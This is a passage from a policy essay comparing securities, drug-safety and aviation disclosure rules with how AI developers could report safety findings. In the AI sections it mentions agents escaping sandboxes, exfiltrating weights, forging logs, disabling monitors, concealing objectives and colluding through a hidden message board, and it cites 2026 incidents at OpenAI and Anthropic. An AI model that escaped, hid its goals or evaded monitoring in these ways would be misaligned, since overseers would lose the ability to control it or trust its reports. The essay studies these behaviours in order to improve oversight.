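Materiality does not by itself create a duty to disclose. In *Basic*, the Court noted that silence is not misleading unless the company has such a duty. The company could have answered questions about its merger talks with "no comment", but it was sued because it denied that the talks were happening.

The Supreme Court sharpened the distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, a unanimous decision from April 2024. A Macquarie subsidiary stored large quantities of a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 an international body threatened demand for this oil by adopting limits on sulphur in shipping fuel, due to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limits with investors. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required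 Macquarie to disclose a known threat to its business, and that its silence was therefore fraud.

The Court held that silence alone cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. An investor must show that the omission made something the company said misleading. Sotomayor compared this to the difference between a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake and admitting only that he had dessert. The SEC can still punish a company that fails to make a required disclosure. Under a separate law, investors can also sue if a company leaves required facts out of the documents it files when it first sells shares to the public.

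An AI developer must determine whether a law, policy or agreement requires it to report an important finding, and whether its public statements would be misleading if they omitted it. A finding may not require an incident report under SB 53 but still make it dishonest for the company to claim that its monitoring is reliable. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

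The rule has the unfortunate side effect of favoring companies that publish nothing about their safety testing, since they make no half-true statements. Publishing detailed system cards gives critics more to find fault with. Legal duties to report particular findings reduce this advantage because they also apply to companies that would otherwise stay silent.

### Four business days to report a cyberattack

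The closest existing model for reporting an AI incident to investors is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form listed companies use to announce important events between regular reports. Under this item, which the SEC adopted in July 2023, a company must file within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident it experienced is material. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company.

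The filing deadline is counted from the day the company decides that the incident is material, which may be long after it discovers the incident. If a company found a break-in on Monday 2 March 2026 and judged it material on Thursday 12 March, the filing was due on Wednesday 18 March. To prevent stalling, the rule requires the company to make that judgment "without unreasonable delay after discovery". When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave an example of unreasonable delay in which a company deliberately postpones a board committee's meeting beyond the time normally needed to convene one.

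A company can file before its investigation is complete, note that some information is not yet available, and amend the filing later. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response if published. The US Attorney General can also permit a delay if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AI reporting rules could include these provisions, which deal sensibly with uncertainty and dangerous information.

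Some of the first filings described incidents that the companies had not found to be material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported under Item 1.05 that hackers linked to the Russian state had read senior leaders' emails, and that the attack had not materially affected its operations. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made a similar filing within days. For the companies, filing early was an easy way to avoid being accused of concealment.

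On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who directed the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. If they reported everything there, investors might mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, or the reverse. He encouraged companies to announce other incidents under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary disclosures. If a company later judged such an incident material, it would file again under Item 1.05 within four business days. Investors can still learn early about a possible problem, and they can see from the choice of item whether the company has judged it material.

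### Four companies that minimised a breach

The SEC has also punished companies that described a cyberattack as less serious than it was. On 22 October 2024 it announced cases against four technology companies affected by the SolarWinds compromise, in which hackers hid malicious code in a routine update to software that thousands of organisations used.

| Company | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors | Penalty |
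|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data | Described the risk of such events as hypothetical | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage as well as emails | Mentioned access to a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | Hackers had entered its systems | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | $995,000 |
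| Mimecast | Hackers had taken source code and encrypted credentials | Left out what kind of code they took and how many credentials they reached | $990,000 |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Their statements predated Item 1.05, so the SEC relied on its general rules against misleading investors.

The SEC also found that Unisys had inadequate procedures for passing information from its security staff to the people who decided what to disclose. OpenAI had a similar weakness in July 2026, when the leaders managing its security incident did not know about the agents' message board. When the internal procedure is itself a legal obligation, a regulator can act without proving that managers lied.

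Two of the five SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They thought the agency was second-guessing the companies and faulting them for omitting details that did not matter to investors. They expected this to encourage other companies to file immaterial information. Their objection has some merit for Mimecast, which had told investors about the attack and the theft of code. It is much weaker for Unisys, because an investor who reads that a break-in might happen will reasonably assume that it has not happened yet.

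### The status of the cyber rule in 2026

In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five banking and financial associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to abolish Item 1.05, which was still in force. The SEC does not appear to have proposed removing it since. The associations argue that general rules would require companies to disclose material incidents even without it. According to Freewritings.law, they also believe that the item leads companies to disclose prematurely and exposes them to lawsuits over incomplete early filings.

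In their letter, the associations also complain about a related rule, Item 106, which requires companies to describe how they manage cyber risk. They say these descriptions have become so similar that investors learn little from them, while attackers may learn about a company's defences. They would prefer companies to give such details to regulators in confidence. The associations represent companies that would benefit from fewer rules, but their criticism could easily apply to AI safety disclosures too. If every developer published nearly identical paragraphs about red-teaming and monitoring, nobody could tell from them which developers had found a problem.

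Even if OpenAI had been a listed company, the rule would not clearly have covered all of its summer incidents. As SIFMA quotes the definition, a cybersecurity incident must jeopardise "a registrant's information systems" or the information in them. (A registrant is a company that files with the SEC.) The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal package service fits this definition. Their attack on Hugging Face's servers fits less well, because it mainly endangered another company's systems. It might have counted only as part of a "series of related unauthorized occurrences", a phrase the associations consider unclear and want removed. A dangerous test result would not meet the definition.

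The SEC has no equivalent item for AI. SIFMA notes that Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks, saying that existing rules already cover material information.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Several frontier developers now have public shareholders, either directly or through a parent company. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)), raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

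OpenAI remains private. It submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). It then ruled out a 2026 listing as it prioritised safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). A private company does not file Form 8-K, so OpenAI had no duty to announce the Hugging Face breach to the stock market. The anti-fraud rule still applies when a private company sells shares, so OpenAI could not lawfully mislead its investors about the breach.

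Anthropic published its listing document, a Form S-1, on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages deal with risk. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that misaligned models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment might decline as a result. It added that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

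These statements are unusually frank for a company selling shares, and the point about measuring alignment is useful to anyone interpreting the company's test results. But most of the passages Nolan quotes describe what could happen. After the Unisys case, such wording is safe only if the company also discloses relevant events that have already happened. This matters for Anthropic because its early Mythos model had left an isolated test system in April.

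The length of Anthropic's risk section is a poor guide to how much investors learned from it. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found much of the document repetitive boilerplate. He thought Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played down the danger to sound like a normal company. A document this long could well bury investors in trivial information, as Marshall warned, even when it contains the important facts.

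Staff had been blunter in public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The State of AI, a website, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

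A 10% chance of extinction would pass any test based on probability and magnitude. But the total mix of information includes what investors already know, and they have heard such estimates before. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A company could therefore argue that repeating a well-known estimate adds nothing. It would have a weaker argument for omitting a specific unpublished finding that made the estimate more credible.

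### When the people at risk are not investors

*Basic* measures magnitude by an event's significance to the company that issued the shares. This is the wrong measure for most AI safety findings, because the people who could be harmed own no shares in the developer, or own too few for the loss to matter.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion discovers a weakness that creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack causing $3 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $3 billion. Shareholders cannot lose more than their investment, so even if the attack destroyed the company, their expected loss would be $1 billion, or 0.1% of its value. A manager could reasonably conclude that a loss of that size was immaterial to shareholders. Investors with shares in many other companies would bear some of the remaining damage, but the materiality test does not count those losses.

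The same calculation makes materiality depend on the developer's size. A finding that could cost $500 million would threaten the survival of a small company and barely affect a trillion-dollar one. The danger to the public might be the same, or greater at the large company if more people used its models.

Investors may welcome a dangerous ability. When Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, it showed that attackers might use such a model, and that OpenAI had a powerful product to sell to companies that want to check their own software for flaws. Good news can be material too, so a listed developer might have to announce such a result. But its lawyers would be thinking about the effect on the share price, and the announcement might not help an official who needed to know whether the safeguards worked.

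Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises the Anthropic document on these grounds and calls for a second prospectus, addressed to the public, covering the risks to them. But a prospectus is poorly suited to reporting an urgent finding, because a company writes one when it sells shares, and competitors and attackers can read it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and with its stated public purpose. Its directors therefore have a legal reason to care about a safety finding even if it would not move the share price. But this duty governs how they run the company and does not change what counts as material to an investor. Under Delaware law,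 only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public whom the company endangered cannot sue on that basis.

Securities law's method of judging what must be disclosed suits AI safety findings better than its measure of harm does. A developer deciding whether to inform a regulator can ask whether the responsible official would probably consider the finding important in deciding whether to act. It can weigh the probability of harm against its magnitude for everyone affected, even before the evidence is statistically significant. It should not judge the size of that harm relative to its own market value.

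Securities law also lets investors who lose money sue, while the new AI laws mostly do not allow private suits. Under SB 53, for example, only the Attorney General can seek penalties. If an investor suit survives the early stages, the investors can obtain internal documents and question the people who decided that a fact was unimportant. Shareholder suits are an unreliable check on safety decisions, since they normally follow a fall in the share price and a near miss may not cause one. Still, a manager at a listed company who labels a finding immaterial has to expect that an opposing lawyer may later read the reasons.

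## Drug safety: which adverse events must be reported

In *Matrixx*, the Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that drug regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has had to specify how much evidence is enough to require a report. A company testing a new drug hears of many illnesses and deaths, because many of the patients were already ill. The drug causes only some of these events, and the company must decide which to report to the FDA, usually before anyone can be sure of the cause.

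In the Code of Federal Regulations, *IND safety reporting* (21 CFR 312.32) covers drugs still in trials. (A company files an IND, or investigational new drug application, before it tests an unapproved drug on people.) The sponsor, which is the company or institution responsible for the trial, must quickly report any event that is serious, unexpected and suspected of being caused by the drug. An event that doesn't meet all three criteria doesn't require an expedited report, but the sponsor may still have to include it in an annual report.

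### Serious, unexpected and suspected

An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in someone who takes the drug, whatever its cause. It is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting or significant incapacity, or a birth defect. An event can also be serious if it endangers the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The rule therefore covers some near misses, such as an allergic attack that closes the airways but is treated successfully by emergency staff. But an event does not count as an immediate risk of death merely because a more severe version might have killed the patient.

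The sponsor describes the drug's known risks to the trial's doctors in the investigator's brochure. An event is unexpected if the brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a milder or more general form. For example, if the brochure lists only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. A reaction known from similar drugs is also unexpected until the brochure lists it for this drug.

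FDA's draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) tries to clear up a confusion between "expected" and "anticipated" events. An expected event is a known or suspected reaction to the drug. An anticipated event would happen to some patients in the trial even without the drug, such as a death from cancer in a cancer trial. A heart attack in a trial of older people is therefore anticipated, but still unexpected if the brochure does not list it. The agency also advised sponsors not to list events that the drug probably did not cause, because listing them "could dilute clinically meaningful risk information".

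An event is suspected if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, meaning that some evidence suggests a causal link. This test is usually the hardest of the three to apply, according to the draft guidance.

If either the investigator or the sponsor thinks an event is serious, the sponsor must treat it as serious, but only the sponsor's view counts on whether the drug caused it. The sponsor should not report an event that the investigator blames on the drug if its own review finds no evidence of a link, and it must report an event that the investigator thinks is unrelated if its review does find evidence. International guidelines would let either party's opinion on causation trigger a report. Prometrika's *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, a summary by a research contractor, explains that the FDA relies on the sponsor because the sponsor usually holds the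 worldwide safety data. That is a good reason, but relying on the sponsor gives the final say on causation to the party with the most to lose from bad news about the drug.

### Three kinds of evidence that the drug is responsible

Sometimes a single case in a trial gives the sponsor reason to suspect the drug. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction in which the skin blisters and peels, is one example, because it is rare and doctors know that drugs often cause it. Many trials are blinded, meaning that patients and doctors do not know who is receiving the drug, so the sponsor should ordinarily find out what the affected patient took. If the patient took a placebo, the drug cannot be responsible and no report is due.

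Other events, such as a ruptured tendon in a young adult, are rare among the people in the trial but do not usually result from drugs. One case might be a coincidence, so the sponsor often needs to see another before it suspects the drug. A single case can still be persuasive if the injury closely followed a dose, or if the problem went away and came back when the patient took the drug again.

Common events require a pooled comparison, in which the sponsor counts them across the whole trial and compares patients who took the drug with those who did not. Suppose 1,000 older patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, with 14 heart attacks in the drug group and 6 in the placebo group. No single case would look suspicious to the doctor treating it, but the comparison suggests that the drug may more than double the risk. Even if the drug had no effect, though, chance would produce a split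 at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

The sponsor should not dismiss the result for that reason. In its draft guidance, the FDA warned that waiting for statistical significance when other evidence points to the drug "may unduly delay" reports of serious events. The sponsor should also consider whether higher doses led to more heart attacks, whether other trials found the same pattern, and whether there is a plausible biological explanation. If the drug also raised blood pressure in animals, for example, 14 against 6 would be much more worrying.

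Sponsors often need pooled analysis because few events can be judged from one or a handful of cases, as DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* notes. Pooled analysis leaves room for disagreement. The FDA advised sponsors that it may help to keep records of their pooled analyses, including those that did not lead to a report. If the agency later disagrees with a decision not to report, it will look mainly at the sponsor's process and reasoning. Sponsors can also set numerical thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

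The rule makes an exception for outcomes that a trial is designed to measure. If a trial compares death rates, the sponsor does not normally send an expedited report for each death, because the trial will count them all. But the sponsor must still report a death from a severe allergic reaction to the drug, because there is direct evidence that the drug caused it. California's exception for tests designed to elicit deception has a similar purpose but lacks this safeguard.

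### The 7-day and 15-day clocks

A sponsor must report a suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of determining that the event qualifies. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must report it within 7 days of first receiving the information.

Suppose a sponsor hears on 1 June that a patient is in hospital with an unexpected liver injury, and decides on 10 June that the case qualifies for reporting. The report is due by 25 June. If the patient's life was in danger, the sponsor must decide and notify the FDA by 8 June.

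A slow decision postpones the longer deadline, as it may in California. Sponsors must review and investigate safety information promptly, but the drug rule does not define "promptly". A slow decision does not postpone the 7-day deadline, which makes sense for the most dangerous cases.

The sponsor must send each report to the FDA and to every investigator giving patients the drug, so that doctors at other sites can watch for the same problem. It must also identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and explain what the new case adds to them. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm.

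Sponsors must also report some findings that are not about an individual patient. These include a clinically important increase in the rate of a known serious reaction, and results from other clinical studies that suggest a significant risk. Sponsors must also report animal or laboratory results that suggest such a risk, for example if a drug causes cancer in rats. The rule's practical guide is that a finding of this kind would ordinarily lead the sponsor to change how it runs the trial or what it tells patients. The sponsor does not have to report a result that is too preliminary to interpret, according to the draft guidance.

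### Why the FDA abandoned "cannot be ruled out"

In 2003 the FDA proposed, but did not adopt, a much broader test of causation, under which sponsors would suspect a drug whenever a link between the drug and the event "cannot be ruled out". Almost everyone who commented on the definition opposed it, according to the FDA's notice of the final rule, *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010). Critics pointed out that nobody can rule out a link entirely, so sponsors would have to report almost every serious, unexpected event. They expected the extra reports to hide real dangers and take staff away from other safety work. They also objected that sponsors would have to unblind many more patients, which could spoil the trials. Three comments supported the definition as a cautious approach.

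The FDA accepted these concerns as legitimate and required positive evidence of a link instead. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the agency already worried under the old rules that sponsors were sending too many uninformative single cases and too few pooled findings, because those rules did not make clear when each was appropriate.

OpenAI used the same phrase in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. The FDA's experience is a good argument against applying that standard to every strange entry in a model's logs, since there would be thousands, but a weaker one against applying it to capability thresholds. A developer has only a few frontier models and a few thresholds for each, so even a cautious standard would produce few notices.

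### What the FDA's oncology office received

Requiring positive evidence of causation was supposed to reduce useless reports, but an audit by Jonathan Jarow and other FDA officials suggests that it did not. According to the abstract of their paper, *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), the FDA's Office of Hematology and Oncology Products, which handles cancer and blood disorders, received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014. The officials drew a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative.

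Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, writes that 54% of the reports concerned expected events, which did not qualify. Only 38 reports met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that the sponsor could have anticipated in such patients even without the drug. A pooled comparison of those events would have been more useful than separate case reports.

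If the same share applied to the earlier years, the office would have received about 70 expedited reports every working day, about 10 of them informative. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 20%, but even at 20%, four in five reports would be of little use. The result may not apply to other kinds of medicine, because cancer patients are often very ill and cancer trials produce many serious events that the drug did not cause. The audit shows that the extra reports could lead the FDA to miss a dangerous drug, but not that this happened.

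The officials found that the number of reports per drug application rose slightly after the 2010 rule. The rule may not have caused the increase, but it did not bring the reduction the FDA had wanted. According to Mezher, the officials blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for reporting pooled findings. A company that operates worldwide may find it easier to send every regulator whatever the broadest rule requires. Jarow said that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

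The FDA has repeatedly tried to clarify the rule. It issued guidance in 2012 and a draft on pooled analysis in 2015, combined the two in the 2021 draft, and published a final version in December 2025. The notice of the final version (FDA, 2025) describes new advice on rare diseases and small research programmes, and changes to the recommended methods for pooled analysis that should reduce the need to unblind trial data. Better instructions may help with unclear thresholds, but they will do less about liability, because a sponsor that fears a lawsuit will still prefer to send a doubtful report.

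### Drugs already on the market

Once a drug is on sale, the Code of Federal Regulations requires its manufacturer to report each adverse event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of first receiving the information. The manufacturer does not have to judge causation in most cases, because the Code's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (2012) covers events "whether or not considered drug related". Events from formal studies are an exception. Under a parallel rule in the Code for drugs sold without an approved application, the company must report such events only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible.

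| | Drug in a trial | Drug on the market |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an event unexpected | The investigator's brochure does not list it, or not in so severe or specific a form | The drug's current labelling does not list it |
| Evidence of causation | The sponsor must find a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event | Not needed, except for events from studies |
| Deadline | 15 days after the sponsor determines that the event qualifies, or 7 days after first receipt if it was fatal or life-threatening | 15 days after first receipt |

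The difference makes sense because a manufacturer usually knows less about patients outside a trial. It may have a short message from a doctor or patient, with no full medical history and no comparison group. If it needed evidence of causation first, it could reject nearly every report for lack of detail. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 85% of adverse event reports go to drug companies before they reach the FDA, so a stricter test would keep much information inside the companies.

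The FDA therefore receives many reports about events that the drug did not cause, and has to look for patterns among them. It can do this only if the reports are in a standard form that makes them easy to count.

### Finding a signal among the reports

Analysts cannot calculate the risk to a patient from a collection of reports, because the reports do not include everyone who took the drug without any trouble. They can check whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug by calculating the proportional reporting ratio, which is the event's share of reports about that drug divided by its share of reports about all other drugs.

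Suppose a database contains these reports of liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

The ratio is (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 100,000), or 0.02 ÷ 0.002, which is 10. Liver failure's share of reports is ten times as large for this drug as for the others. With 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

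A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, because doctors may prescribe it mainly to people who already have liver disease. News coverage can also change the ratio, even though the drug is as dangerous as before. If a newspaper article about the drug and liver failure prompts 20 more reports of old cases, the ratio rises to almost 20. If an article about headaches prompts 1,000 reports of headaches instead, the ratio falls to 5.

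The ratio can also mislead when there are few reports. If a new drug has only 100 reports and one mentions liver failure, the ratio is already 5. Analysts therefore use the ratio to choose which reports to read closely, then look for the same kinds of evidence as in a trial, such as timing, dose and a plausible mechanism.

### Events that nobody reports, and reports that come late

The FDA's oncology office received too many reports, but systems that rely on doctors and patients to volunteer them receive far too few. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that estimated how many reactions were missing by comparing those that researchers found through intensive data collection with those reported to the local, regional or national system. If researchers found 100 reactions in a hospital and the system had received 6 of them, the under-reporting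 rate would be 94%.

The review is the usual source for the estimate that about 94% of adverse drug reactions go unreported. The figure mostly reflects the behaviour of health professionals, so it does not show how much manufacturers withhold. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A doctor who does not know what to report, or doubts that reporting will make any difference, may never report a reaction.

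Manufacturers have a legal duty to report, and most of the reports they send arrive on time. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. According to BioPharma Dive, there were 1.6 million reports, of which 160,383, or about 10%, missed the 15-day deadline. About 40,500 of the late reports involved deaths, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

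This pattern is worrying because deaths are the events the FDA most needs to hear about. Companies may have delayed these reports deliberately or spent longer investigating the deaths. Kenneth Getz of Tufts University told BioPharma Dive that companies should not put speed ahead of accuracy. But the rules let manufacturers add information after an initial report, so accuracy is a poor excuse for missing the first deadline.

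The study could examine only the reports that manufacturers sent. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA*, Karaca-Mandic warned that the study probably understated the problem, because companies could avoid reporting an event at all by "downward classifying" it as non-serious. Detecting this under-classification requires looking at the company's own records, because a database of submitted reports doesn't show it.

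### The 80,000 reports that Roche had not assessed

In May 2012, British inspectors examined the drug maker Roche's records during a routine inspection. The European Medicines Agency, which oversees medicines in the European Union, announced that the inspection had found some 80,000 reports about Roche medicines sold in the United States. Nobody had assessed whether the company needed to send them to European authorities as suspected adverse reactions. They included 15,161 reports of deaths.

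According to Cheng (2012), in *Medicine agency*, the reports came from a programme that helped American patients with insurance problems such as reimbursement. Many of the medicines were for cancer, so a large number of deaths was unsurprising, and the agency did not know whether the patients had died of their illness or because of a drug. At that point it had no evidence that the failure had harmed patients, but nobody could properly judge the drugs' safety without assessing the reports.

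Roche already had the reports, but its staff had not entered them in the company's global safety database (Wise, 2012, *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*). The people running the programme dealt with insurance and could easily have regarded a patient's death as a reason to close a file. The safety staff never saw the reports, so they could not assess them. Three months later, at the European Commission's request, the agency opened an infringement procedure that covered 19 marketed drugs and could lead to financial penalties (BioSpace, *European Medicines Agency Probes Roche for Reporting Failures*).

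AI developers also hold safety information in places they did not set up for safety. A customer may describe a model's dangerous behaviour in a complaint about a bill, and engineers may record an agent's escape as a network fault. A developer needs to identify every system that might contain a finding and make someone responsible for passing findings on, because better criteria for the safety team would not solve this problem.

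### Applying the three tests to AI findings

Keeping the three tests separate would help an AI developer avoid the common mistake of judging a problem less severe because its cause is familiar or uncertain. OpenAI's staff may have made this mistake in May when they treated their agents' behaviour as ordinary reward hacking. Under the drug rule's definition of "unexpected", a general entry for reward hacking would not cover agents that leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission, because that behaviour is more specific and more severe.

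To apply this test, a developer needs an equivalent of the investigator's brochure. The latest system card or risk assessment could serve, if it describes known behaviours precisely and gives their rates. But a developer might list every conceivable misbehaviour so that nothing was ever unexpected. The drug rule limits this by requiring a report when a known serious reaction becomes significantly more frequent, and an AI rule would need the same provision.

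The kinds of evidence used in drug safety also apply fairly well to AI. A few behaviours, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server or forging an entry in its activity log, are hard to explain as accidents, so one clear case should be enough to suspect the model. An unusual network request may be a software fault, but the same request from several agents on separate tasks deserves more suspicion. False statements about completed work are so common that a single one is very weak evidence, so a developer would have to compare rates. Doctors have learned from long experience which illnesses suggest that a drug is the cause. AI developers have much less experience, so any similar list of model behaviours will contain mistakes.

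### When there is no control group

A developer that finds a problem during ordinary internal use usually has no good comparison for it. Even the previous model is a poor comparison, because staff tend to give a newer model longer and harder tasks, which offer more opportunities to misbehave. Drug sponsors have a similar difficulty with rare diseases, where a trial may have no comparison group. In its draft guidance, the FDA called these trials especially challenging and advised sponsors to use their judgement and consider discussing their plans with the agency beforehand.

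A developer can sometimes create a control group afterwards, which is harder to do with patients. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring program while working on a task. Staff could run the task 1,000 times with the monitor blocking the model's goal and 1,000 times with the monitor present but not blocking it. If the model switches off the monitor 14 times in the first set and once in the second, it probably does so because the monitor blocks its goal. Similar rates would suggest a random error. This comparison would help staff apply California's deception category.

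Failure to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises the reruns as a test might behave well in all 2,000 and still misbehave in the original setting. A developer should not withdraw a suspicion merely because the behaviour did not recur in the reruns.

The proportional reporting ratio could help staff prioritize monitoring alerts. If 9 of 300 alerts about a new model concern attempts to disable monitoring, compared with 60 of 12,000 alerts about earlier models, the ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. Staff should read those nine alerts before most of the others. They should also check whether the company recently improved its detection of such attempts, because that would raise the ratio even if the models behaved identically.

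### When there is no patient

Seriousness is harder to apply to AI findings because the drug rule defines it mainly by what happened to a patient. When a test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, nobody has been hurt, so there is no injury to attribute to the model.

The duty to report animal and laboratory findings is the better comparison. A sponsor must report that a drug causes cancer in rats if this suggests a significant risk to people, even when no patient has become ill. A similar rule for AI would fill the gap that the American laws leave for dangerous test results, without broadening the definition of "incident" to include them.

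The rule's practical guide to significance would work for AI too. A finding that would ordinarily lead a careful developer to restrict access, add safeguards or stop a test is probably significant. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra in August 2026 would qualify, since it led the company to pause some internal work. The word "ordinarily" matters because, if the duty depended only on what the developer actually did, a company could avoid reporting by leaving its safeguards unchanged.

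Laboratory findings also have to be reliable enough to interpret. For an AI test, this means checking whether the answers were in the model's training data or the model exploited a fault in the test. These checks should have a deadline, because otherwise a developer could call any unwelcome result preliminary for months.

### Who should do the filtering

In a drug trial, investigators must tell the sponsor about serious adverse events immediately, even if they do not think the drug caused them. OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting* explains that "immediately" generally means within one calendar day. The sponsor then decides what to send to the FDA, since doctors at one hospital may see only a single case and the sponsor can compare it with cases from elsewhere.

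AI developers could divide the work in the same way. On-call staff would pass on every potentially serious finding without first establishing its cause, and a central team would decide whether it was reportable. Under this rule, OpenAI's on-call staff could still have let the test continue on 27 June 2026, but someone else would have learned of the finding the same day. The central team should not be able to lower a finding's severity on its own. In a drug trial, an event remains serious if the investigator thinks it is, even if the sponsor disagrees.

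Under this arrangement, the company handles much of the noise itself, and it has the logs and staff to do so. But it can also discard a finding that an outsider would have wanted to see. Drug inspectors can ask for the records, as they did at Roche, and an AI rule that relied on a central team would need to let inspectors do the same.

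## Aviation: voluntary disclosure in return for leniency

Inspectors found Roche's unassessed reports by visiting the company and examining its records. Regulators cannot inspect everything, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also gives airlines a reason to come forward. If an airline discovers that it has broken a safety rule, reports this quickly and fixes the cause, the FAA does not fine it. Similar programmes cover pilots, mechanics and other staff. Besides these voluntary programmes, the law requires reports of certain serious failures, whether or not the reporter benefits.

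### What an airline must do to avoid a penalty

The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), a guidance circular, sets five conditions for accepting a company's disclosure:

- The company told the FAA immediately, no later than 24 hours after detecting the apparent violation, and before the FAA learned of it in another way.
- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- It does not raise reasonable doubt about whether the company is qualified to operate.
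- The company immediately stopped the conduct that led to the violation.
- It has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" with a timetable and a later self-audit to check that the fix worked.

Reckless conduct means gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it, so ordinary carelessness can qualify for leniency. The company also does not have to be sure that it broke a rule, because the FAA wants to hear about apparent violations and closes the case without action if none occurred. An airline therefore has no reason to finish its legal analysis before contacting the FAA, whereas a developer may have a reason to do so before reporting under SB 53.

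The FAA ordinarily refuses a disclosure that a company makes during an inspection, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident. Otherwise a company could stay silent until it was about to be caught and still avoid the penalty.

A disclosure from an airline goes through six stages:

1. The airline sends a first notice, which describes the violation, how long it went undetected and what the airline did to stop it. A senior manager must submit the notice or sign a letter confirming that management knows about it.
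2. The FAA's principal inspector for that airline accepts the notice, returns it for more information or rejects it. A senior manager in the inspector's office must agree to an acceptance.
3. The airline sends a written report on the root causes and the proposed fix.
4. The inspector assesses the risk and can ask for changes to the fix.
5. The airline carries out the fix and audits the result while the FAA monitors its progress.
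6. The inspector and the senior manager sign off, and the FAA closes the case.

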